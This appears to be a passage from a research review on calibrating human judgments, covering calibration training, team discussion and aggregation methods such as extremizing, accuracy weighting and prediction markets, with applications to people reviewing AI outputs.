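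In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) directly measured the calibration of 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course gave them repeated tests with feedback and taught two main techniques, the equivalent bet test and the premortem. In the equivalent bet test, the analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. An analyst who says 80% but would rather spin the wheel should lower the number, and one who would rather bet on the answer should raise it. In the premortem, the analyst assumes that the answer is wrong and explains how that could have happened.

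Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident on the ranges, which contained the true figure only 56% of the time, averaged over both tests. The course reduced this overconfidence by 1.17 standard deviations. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident before the course, and it made them more so, by 0.37 standard deviations.

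The study had no control group, but a difference in difficulty between the two sets of true-or-false questions would not alone explain why the analysts became more underconfident. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which would have made them less underconfident if their confidence had stayed the same. Their average confidence must therefore have fallen by more than four percentage points. Improvement on one task was uncorrelated with improvement on the other (r = −.06), although both drew on knowledge of city populations.

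### Does training only teach people to avoid extreme numbers?

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not make the analysts better at sensing when they were right. They note that the course's examples and warnings dealt mostly with overconfidence, and that the premortem involves looking for reasons to doubt an answer but never for reasons to trust it. Lowering confidence could do harm at work, because analysts were underconfident in an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, which Kelly and Mandel cite.

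The objection can be tested against the tournament results because it has implications for resolution. If training only leads a forecaster to say 85% wherever they would have said 95%, calibration can improve, but resolution will not change. If the forecaster also starts giving the same probability to cases that used to get two different ones, resolution will stay the same or fall.

Tournament training raised resolution, so it cannot have worked only by discouraging extreme forecasts. The measurement problem described above makes the size of that rise uncertain, but the Brier scores support the same conclusion. Forecasters who were already close to calibrated had little to gain from making their forecasts less extreme, yet their Brier scores improved by 6 to 12%. The most likely explanation is that the module taught forecasters to use reference classes, which help them distinguish common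 events from rare ones. A warning about overconfidence doesn't help them decide which forecasts to change. Training could also have raised resolution by reducing random variation in people's forecasts.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment where the objection holds. The researchers asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. The novices first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more and saw the output of an AI model that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new images with no feedback and no AI, for a chance at a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

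Every participant saw output from the same model, in one of three forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from people's probability judgments. Another group saw the probabilities rescaled to match the model's accuracy, with most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The researchers describe the change with the equation

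log-odds of a blast = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

where α = 1 and β = 0 mean perfect calibration, and α below 1 means that people's numbers are too extreme. In this group, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If β is ignored, a stated probability of 95% was worth about 70% before people saw the AI's output and about 83% afterwards.

Their resolution rose by 0.010, which was not reliably more than in the other groups, and all three groups improved equally at telling the two kinds of cell apart. The researchers then used the equation to convert each stated probability into the probability it actually corresponded to. This step cancels any uniform adjustment, so any remaining gain must come from better knowledge of which cells are hard. That gain was slight and no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only words. The participants had learned the AI's general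 level of caution but not which cells called for it.

The added caution was still useful to this group. Adding up the parts of their Brier score gives roughly 0.255 in the first phase (on the scale from 0 to 1), slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.22 in the last. The caution would not help a reviewer choose which cases to recheck, though, because lowering confidence uniformly leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The experiment also does not show whether the caution lasts, because it tested people within a single session.

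### Confidence training for people who use AI advice

Good calibration could help people decide when to follow an AI. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which people's ability and calibration together determined how much they gained from an AI's help. But few experiments have trained people to calibrate their confidence and then given them AI advice.

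The most direct study is *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), in which participants predicted people's incomes from short profiles. The researchers first tried three methods on 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to name features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason for being wrong. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. The third made 20 extra predictions beforehand. After each one, they saw the right answer and a note on their confidence, and at the end they saw a chart of their calibration. A control group did none of this.

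Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins used for betting were worth too little; the largest possible bet was worth five cents. The bets were also poorly designed because they paid even odds. A person who thinks an answer has probability p of being right expects to win b(2p − 1) coins from a bet of b, so the best choice for any p above 50% is to bet the maximum. Someone who is 55% sure should therefore bet the same amount as someone who is 95% sure, and neither has a reason to work out how sure they are.

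People in the control group were the worst calibrated, but rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who had received feedback or considered the opposite. The latter also found the task more demanding.

Ma and colleagues then gave AI advice to 117 people, 57 of whom had first gone through the feedback session. The AI was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Trained people were better calibrated before they saw the advice. Their final answers were more accurate, and they less often ended up wrong when the AI was right. But they did no better than untrained people when the AI was wrong, which is the situation that matters most for someone overseeing AI. Training had made them more likely to side with whichever party was more confident, and this leads to errors when the AI is confidently wrong.

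The feedback session may also have taught people the task itself. It showed them the right answers to 20 profiles, and their accuracy before any advice was higher than the control group's. When an overconfident person gets more answers right, their calibration error falls even if their confidence never changes. Separating the two effects would require a control group that sees the same 20 answers without the notes on confidence.

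Results with language models are less encouraging. *Designing Against Deskilling* gave some participants feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking while they used a language model. On the final test, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for people who used the model without this feedback. The difference could easily be due to chance, though with only six questions per person, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

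Asking for advice may be a sign of poor calibration. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence tracked accuracy less closely among people who chose to ask an AI for advice. In a second study, seeing advice did not weaken this link, so the first result may be due to the kind of people who ask, or to the effect of choosing to rely on the advice.

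People can also learn how far to trust a particular AI, which is a different skill from judging their own answers. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI whose stated confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed, so that it was more often right when it claimed to be unsure. With feedback after every trial, they learned to interpret the AI's confidence even when it was misleading. The researchers made this fairly easy, since an ideal observer could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

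Without feedback, people may not learn whether an AI is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. For some participants the model had always argued for the right answer, and for others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's record made no reliable difference.

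## Does discussion in teams improve calibration?

Working in a team made the Good Judgment Project's forecasters clearly more accurate but only slightly better calibrated. Their accuracy rose more than their confidence, so discussion did not make them more overconfident, contrary to what some older research on groups would suggest. Most other studies of discussion have measured accuracy rather than calibration.

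### Working alone, seeing the crowd and working in teams

In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues found that teams were the most accurate, followed by people who worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, and then by people who saw no one else's forecasts. Judging by the test statistics, each group outperformed the next by about a third of a standard deviation. How people worked accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters in each year, compared with about 2% for training.

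The table shows how much better each group's Brier scores were than those of people with the same training who saw no one else's forecasts. The scores use the scale from 0 to 2 and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Year, training and way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, none, saw the crowd | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Year 1, none, team | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
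| Year 1, scenario, saw the crowd | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Year 1, scenario, team | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Year 1, probability, saw the crowd | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Year 1, probability, team | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Year 2, none, team | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Year 2, probability, team | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, teamwork improved scores by 0.01 to 0.05. The teams' lead was usually larger in the last week than in the first, perhaps because teammates shared news as it came in. These raw averages do not correct for which questions forecasters chose, so the standardised comparison is a more reliable measure of the effect's size.

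In the second year, teamwork helped untrained people more than trained ones (p = .018 for the interaction), which suggests that the benefits of training and teamwork partly overlap. Team members updated their forecasts slightly more often than people working alone, but their advantage remained after the researchers controlled for update frequency and the date of the first forecast.

Teams outperformed people who saw the crowd's forecasts, but they had no systematic display of their own members' forecasts, so their advantage probably didn't come from seeing each other's numbers. It may have come from discussion, the motivation of belonging to a team, or the extra instruction in group work that only teams received. Team members who commented more had lower (better) Brier scores, with correlations of −.19 in the first year and −.22 in the second. This is weak evidence that commenting helps,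 because keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better.

### Accuracy rose more than confidence

When Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts, how forecasters worked (for example, alone or in teams) affected resolution in both years, accounting for about 9% of the variation between forecasters in the first year and 7% in the second. They report an effect on calibration only for the second year (p = .008), which accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Team members answered fewer questions than people working alone, so, as with training, the narrow bins may overstate the gain in resolution and understate any gain in calibration.

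In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) used a simpler measure that avoids those bins. They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years, including the two that Mellers and colleagues studied. Their analysis did not include the elite teams. They measured confidence in each forecast as the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, then checked how often that outcome occurred.

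| Condition | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Teamwork raised accuracy by about two percentage points and confidence by less than one, whereas training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence. Teamwork reduced overconfidence by about 1.5 points without training and 1.3 with it, but neither reduction was statistically significant on its own. The only reliable differences in overconfidence were between untrained people working alone and the two trained groups, which were less overconfident.

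Overconfidence varied more among members of untrained teams (a standard deviation of 12.5 points) than among people working alone (about 9.5), and it varied least in trained teams (7.3). Discussion without training may therefore have left some people much worse calibrated than the average suggests. Working in a team also did not eliminate misplaced certainty. Across all four conditions, forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts of 95%, and the same drop appeared in each condition.

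### How discussion can help or harm

A teammate may have read a report the others missed or may notice a flaw in someone's reasoning, and people may work harder when others will see the result. Mellers and colleagues credit the teams' success to members who shared news articles, explained their reasons and encouraged one another.

But people may also copy a popular forecast without thinking it through, which is called herding. As Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, averaging relies on diverse and independent opinions, and discussion tends to reduce both. Suppose that each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

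σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of five independent forecasts, each with variance σ², has a variance of one fifth of σ². If the correlation between each pair of forecasts is 0.5, the variance of the average is three fifths of σ², so the five forecasts are worth fewer than two independent ones. Anyone who treats the group's agreement as five separate confirmations will be overconfident.

In groupthink, members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about examining the alternatives, so they keep their doubts to themselves. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. If all the members have read an article saying that a prime minister's position is safe, but only one knows that a coalition partner is about to leave, the discussion may keep returning to the article. The other members then become more confident without learning the decisive fact.

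*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1996 review in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most of the experiments. Moore and colleagues suggest that the tournament's teams avoided such problems because their members were strangers who met only online, had no purpose except accuracy and did not need to get along. The project also told them to challenge one another with evidence. Horowitz and colleagues add that most members used pseudonyms, that teams had no appointed leader, and that everyone entered their own forecast, so no one had to agree. All the teams shared these conditions, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The forecasters were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015).

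Teams did not do better on every question. One, posed on 1 September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events happen in a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

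A person who forecast 15% throughout would have scored about 1.44, and one who forecast 19% about 1.31. Discussion may have led the teams to set their probabilities too low, but one unexpected outcome is not enough evidence to conclude this. If a well-calibrated team gives many events a probability of 15%, about one in seven of them will happen, and the team will score badly on those.

### What the best teams wrote to each other

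Horowitz and colleagues analysed forecasters' comments from the second and third years. In their data, ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals, while elite teams were much more accurate. Members of elite teams wrote longer first explanations and were more likely to continue the conversation.

Elite teams also shared the writing more evenly. Their most active member typically posted three to six times as many comments on a question as the average member. In other teams, the ratio was eight or more on about half of the questions. In a team of 12, a ratio of eight means one person wrote two thirds of the comments. The ratio is also high when one person comments and the rest say nothing, so it may not mean that someone dominated a lively discussion.

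Accuracy rose with the share of team members who commented, up to about 40%, and then levelled off. The comparison controlled for whether a team was untrained, trained or elite, but not for its members' ability or motivation.

The researchers also used a topic model, which finds topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. One topic concerned teammates and what people had learned from them, and two others concerned the analysis of evidence and probabilities. In elite teams, forecasts tended to be more accurate when their explanations combined talk of teammates with analysis, although the result for one of the two analysis topics was only marginally significant. For example, one forecaster had planned to skip a question about Turkey, but read teammates' links and concluded that the ruling party was too weak to get its plan even to a referendum. The researchers did not find this pattern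 in other teams, and they did not measure calibration.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The Delphi method is the best-known procedure for keeping the information that discussion brings while limiting the pressure to agree. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator shows them the group's answers, and they answer again, usually without talking to each other directly. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues summarise reviews which found that answers often converge over the rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on showing people the reasons behind the other answers as well as the numbers.

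In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants hold an open discussion between two rounds of estimates. Each participant first researches a question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability. They then see one another's estimates and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question with a facilitator's help. Finally, each makes a second, anonymous estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the organisers combine the second estimates by formula.

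Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in IARPA's tournament, where 150 people in groups of about ten answered at least one of 155 questions. After discussion, most participants were more accurate by Brier score, and the ranges between their lowest and highest estimates were narrower, which the researchers treat as greater confidence. The data cannot show whether confidence rose too much, because a single event either happens or does not, and its outcome cannot show whether a range of 60% to 80% was too narrow. The researchers also did not compare calibration before and after discussion.

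People who commented more, or who added or viewed more sources, had better Brier scores, but they did not reliably give narrower ranges. Hanea and colleagues suggest that people became more confident because they saw other members' ranges, not because of the discussion. If so, confidence and accuracy rose for different reasons, and there is some risk that confidence will rise more than accuracy. Among people who answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

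The study had no group that estimated twice without discussion, so making a second estimate may by itself explain part of the gain. According to *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, discussion seemed to cause only a fairly small loss of independence, and improved group accuracy made up for it.

### Discussing in small groups, then averaging

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a better test of whether estimates improve simply because people answer a second time. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight questions about quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. From the first answers to the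 second, the error of the averaged estimates fell by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed, and by much more on questions they had.

The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent answers.

Averaging a large crowd removes most random error but leaves any bias that the whole crowd shares. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers (p = .03). Discussion also made answers more similar within groups and more different between groups. Greater spread between groups cannot by itself bring an average closer to the truth, so the advantage over the large crowd must have come mainly from the smaller bias. The convergence within groups makes it better to combine answers from different groups. Averages of answers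 from people in different groups had 26% less error than averages from the same number of people who had talked to each other.

Groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, tested what kind of reasoning helps. They told 30 groups of four to break each problem into smaller estimates, and 30 others to share their first answers and combine them. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group using the first method might compare it to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, and arrive at 350 metres. The groups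 told to break problems up made smaller errors, but the difference was modest (0.26 standard deviations, p = .04).

In another experiment, people who worked in groups to break problems into parts improved more than people who used the same method alone. Reasoning together may have helped, but a group of four also has four people's knowledge to draw on. To separate these effects, researchers could give people working alone the facts that a group's members know, without the discussion.

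Both teams of researchers also asked people how confident they were in their individual answers before and after discussion. Neither reports whether confidence matched accuracy, so these experiments don't show whether discussion made people more confident than their better answers justified.

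## Does combining many judgments by formula improve calibration?

Averaging several people's probabilities improves accuracy but tends to leave the result underconfident. Extremizing, which moves the average away from 50%, can correct this when people have different information, but it makes the result worse when they share information or a mistake. The tournament's most successful formulas also dropped old forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records. That weighting requires past results, which an organisation overseeing AI may not have.

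### Why averages are accurate but underconfident

Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors, 0.16 and 0.01, average 0.085, but their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of only 0.0625. For any n forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures disagreement, so whenever forecasters disagree, the error of their average forecast is smaller than their average individual error. The best forecaster may still be more accurate than the average forecast.

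Much of the disagreement is random error, which cancels out when judgments are averaged. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used a statistical model to separate the effects of averaging in the Good Judgment Project's data. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before each question was settled, averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1 by reducing random error. About 0.02 of that gain was lost because the average was biased and left some of the forecasters' information unused.

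An average of several people's probabilities can be underconfident even if each person is perfectly calibrated. For example, two judges might check AI answers, half of which are right. Each judge gives every answer either a 70% or a 30% chance of being right and is calibrated at both levels, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 answers, on average, both judges lean the right way on 49, both lean the wrong way on 9, and they disagree on 42, where their average is 50%. When they agree, their average gives 70% confidence in their shared view, but that view is right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84%.

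| Forecast | Calibration term | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0 | 0.210 |
| Average of the two | 0.012 | 0.193 |
| Average, with 84% in place of 70% and 16% in place of 30% | 0 | 0.181 |

Averaging improved accuracy here but worsened calibration. The last step restored calibration and left resolution unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them, even if each forecaster uses their own information perfectly.

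### Two reasons to extremize

The usual correction replaces the average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula multiplies the log-odds of the average by a. When a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. When a = 1, the average doesn't change, and when a is below 1, it moves towards 50%. For the two judges above, a = 2 is exactly right, because two independent and equally strong pieces of evidence together have twice the log-odds of one.

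*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible estimate is 90%, random error can raise a forecast by at most 10 points but can lower it by up to 90. Such errors pull the mean towards 50%, but not the median. Second, forecasters know they lack some of the relevant facts, so they sensibly state less confidence than their own evidence suggests. The group lacks fewer facts, so its combined forecast deserves more confidence. The forecasters' caution pulls both the mean and the median towards 50%.

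Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of *a* on 80 two-outcome questions from the tournament's first year. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

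The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needed more extremizing than the median, and people who thought they knew little needed more than those who thought they knew a lot. But the reductions are probably too large, because the researchers chose the extremizing parameter a on the same questions they used to measure the benefit. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing hurts accuracy most on such questions.

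Another method avoids the problem at the ends of the scale by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) multiply the average log-odds by a single number and convert the result back to a probability. They tested the method on forecasts by more than 1,300 people. The ordinary average of 60% and 95% is 77.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 84% before any extremizing. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first replace them, for example with 1% and 99%.

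The right multiplier is hard to know in advance. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that the best value lay between 1.161 and 3.921. An average of 70% would become 73% at the lower end and 97% at the upper end.

### When extremizing does harm

If the two judges above had read the same explanation and always gave the same answer, their 70% would already be correct. Extremizing it to 84% would make the combined forecast overconfident by 14 points and worsen its Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. On any single answer, two forecasts of 70% look the same whether the judges' evidence is shared or independent, so whoever combines them has to know how much evidence the judges share, or estimate it from past results.

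Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a formula meant to infer this from the forecasts themselves. Very large disagreements can only arise if some forecasts contain random error, so the spread of the forecasts sets a minimum for that error. The formula treats part of the remaining disagreement as a sign of separate information and extremizes accordingly. It was the most accurate of the five statistical formulas they compared that need no past results. But when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, it did worse than simply averaging the forecasts on a scale similar to log-odds. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their disagreement was mostly random.

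The project itself extremized less for teams. In the tournament's fourth year, it used a = 1.5 for ordinary teams and a = 1.32 for elite ones (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*).

Overconfidence also reduces the need for extremizing, and can mean that the combined forecast should be made less extreme instead. Baron and colleagues found other data in which the best a was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already much too extreme. Since people who judge AI answers are often overconfident, using the tournament's value of a could make their combined judgments worse.

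The formula also assumes a prior probability of 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should move a forecast away from the actual prior, the probability before anyone looked at the case. Suppose 10% of an AI agent's actions are harmful, and two reviewers with independent evidence each give one action a 20% chance of being harmful. Both estimates are above 10%, and combining the evidence correctly raises the probability to 36%. The formula with a = 2 lowers it to 6%, because 20% is below 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, warn of a related problem when all the forecasters start from the same biased prior.

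### Errors that judges share

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. The formula for correlated errors in the section on teams puts the error variance of an average of n judges at ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times one judge's variance, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, going from five judges to twenty lowers the variance only from 60% to 52.5% of one judge's. No number of judges can bring it below 50%, which two judges with independent errors would reach. The same limit applies when several people or a panel of AI judges vote on an AI debate.

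This may be one reason why large crowds added little in the tournament, where Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found only a small further improvement from averaging 75 untrained forecasters instead of five. Letting people see each other's answers can increase the correlation. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people. Crowds beat the average individual overall, but social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

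Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that can find the right answer even when most people make the same mistake. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of reviewers accept an AI's argument, but on average they predicted that 75% would. The method rejects the argument because 40% of reviewers rejected it, compared with a predicted 25%. The idea is that reviewers who spotted a subtle flaw know that others will miss it, while those who missed it expect little dissent. The method needs no past results, but it produces a verdict without a probability, so it does not improve calibration by itself.

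### Weighting by date and past accuracy

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) show in *Are markets more accurate than polls* how much each step of a typical tournament formula added. They studied 535 volunteers who traded in one of the project's prediction markets and had to state their own probability before each trade. The researchers combined these probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions, using settings they had chosen on an earlier year's data.

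| Combination of stated probabilities | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized, with a = 2 | 0.210 |

Dropping old forecasts and weighting by accuracy each improved the score by more than 0.03, while extremizing improved it by only 0.007. Extremizing might have helped more if it had come first, because recent forecasts from accurate people are probably less cautious already. Dropping old forecasts helps because news arrives while a question is open, so it would help little when people judge a finished AI answer.

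The accuracy weights ran from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best and were then raised to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. In the fourth-year formula for ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. In a group of 17 where everyone else was at the median, that person would carry half the total weight. Giving skilled forecasters this much weight means that fewer random errors cancel out, so it helps only if the records reflect skill.

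In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) weight people by how much they add to the group. A person's contribution is the average difference between the group's score with and without them on past questions. Budescu and Chen drop people whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. Someone who is right when most others are wrong therefore gets much more weight than someone who is accurate but always agrees with the majority.

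The test used 104 events from a public forecasting website and the 420 people who had forecast at least ten of them. The table shows the results converted to the tournament's scale.

| Weights | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.325 |
| Equal, positive contributors only | 0.271 |
| In proportion to contribution | 0.235 |
| By each person's own past score | 0.453 |

Contribution weighting reduced the error by 28%, and more than half of that reduction came from dropping people who made the group worse. Weighting by people's own scores did far worse than equal weights, although it helped in the experiment by Dana and colleagues. Budescu and Chen argue that such scores are not very informative because nearly everyone does well on some questions and badly on others. That could explain why weighting by scores didn't help, but not why it did worse than equal weights. People on this website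 chose their own questions, so those with good scores may often have picked easy ones.

The first test used later events to set the weights for earlier ones, which a real forecaster could not do. Budescu and Chen then predicted 90 new events using weights based only on events already settled, and contribution weighting beat equal weights on 71 of them. They report a 39% improvement, but their average scores imply 26% under the definition they used for the first test.

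The gains were much smaller, about 7%, among professional economists forecasting European inflation. For economic growth, neither equal weights nor contribution weights did better than assigning the same probability to every range of outcomes.

### Prediction markets against polls

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $100, if an event happens. A price of $60 implies a probability of about 60%. Traders who have done well have more money to bet with, so they influence the price more, without anyone calculating weights.

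In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), a team led by Pavel Atanasov compared prediction markets with polls, in which people state probabilities directly. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and followed 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate people and recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. According to Berger's *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017), the weights reflected people's behaviour as well as their records, and the comparison left out the project's elite forecasters. Team members could also talk to each other, so the result does not show that the formula alone beats a market.

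The type of market matters too. The traders in that study could only trade with one another, which works poorly when few are active. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues report an experiment on 147 questions in which a market with an automated trading partner scored 0.211 and the older type scored 0.245, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The following year, they compared the automated type with ordinary teams on 136 questions. The teams' forecasts, combined with the full formula, scored 0.203 and the market scored 0.215, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple average of the teams' forecasts scored 0.228, so the formula improved on it by 11%. The gain was 26% in the experiment by Dana and colleagues. It was perhaps smaller for teams because their members had already shared news and arguments.

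Dana and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because the same people traded and stated probabilities. Market prices scored 0.227 and the combined probabilities scored 0.210, a difference that could again be due to chance. Averaging the two also gave 0.210, which was reliably better than prices alone, so people's stated probabilities contained information that was missing from the prices. However, the traders saw the current price before stating a probability, so their answers already reflected some of the information in it.

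Few of these studies measured calibration separately. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues did, and found calibration terms of 0.008 for the ordinary teams' combined forecasts and 0.011 for the ordinary market, on a scale from 0 to 2. On a two-outcome question, 0.008 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. They don't report a calibration term for the simple average, so we can't tell from their data how much the formula improved calibration.

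A market made up of the project's best forecasters had a larger term of 0.021, and its prices were underconfident. Extremizing them with a = 1.32 improved their Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. In the older type of market studied by Dana and colleagues, extremizing prices did not help.

Prediction markets can be very well calibrated over a long period. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error of less than one percentage point across 1,141 markets over 12 years. Hypermind did this analysis itself, and the average can hide errors in opposite directions on different kinds of question.

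### What each method needs to know

| Method | Past results needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or average log-odds | None | A rule for 0% and 100% if using log-odds |
| Extremizing | The group's results on similar cases, to choose a | A sensible prior probability |
| The formula that infers shared information | None | A prior probability |
| Dropping old forecasts | Earlier results, to choose how many to keep | Dated forecasts |
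| Weighting by accuracy | Each person's results | Questions of comparable difficulty |
| Weighting by contribution | Each person's and the group's results on the same questions | Several people per question |
| Prediction market | None at the start, but outcomes must arrive to reward good traders | Enough traders or an automated trading partner |
| Picking the unexpectedly popular answer | None | Each person's prediction of the others' answers |

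Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but a person who approves an AI's answer may never find out whether it was right. An organisation could build a record of its judges' accuracy by mixing in outputs that experts have already checked. Extremizing needs the fewest checked outputs, because it uses all the judges' results to set a single number. Weighting the judges requires a separate record for each one, and short records mostly reflect luck. If one judge is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the weaker judge will do at least as well over ten verdicts about 40% of the time.

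## Does picking the best judges improve calibration?

In their second year, the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters were more accurate and better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams. But they had talented teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder than everyone else, so picking good people may explain only part of their lead. An organisation that does not know the right answers can compare its judges with one another. This comparison identifies accurate judges when the group is mostly right, but it favours people who share the group's mistakes, including its miscalibration.

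### The elite teams

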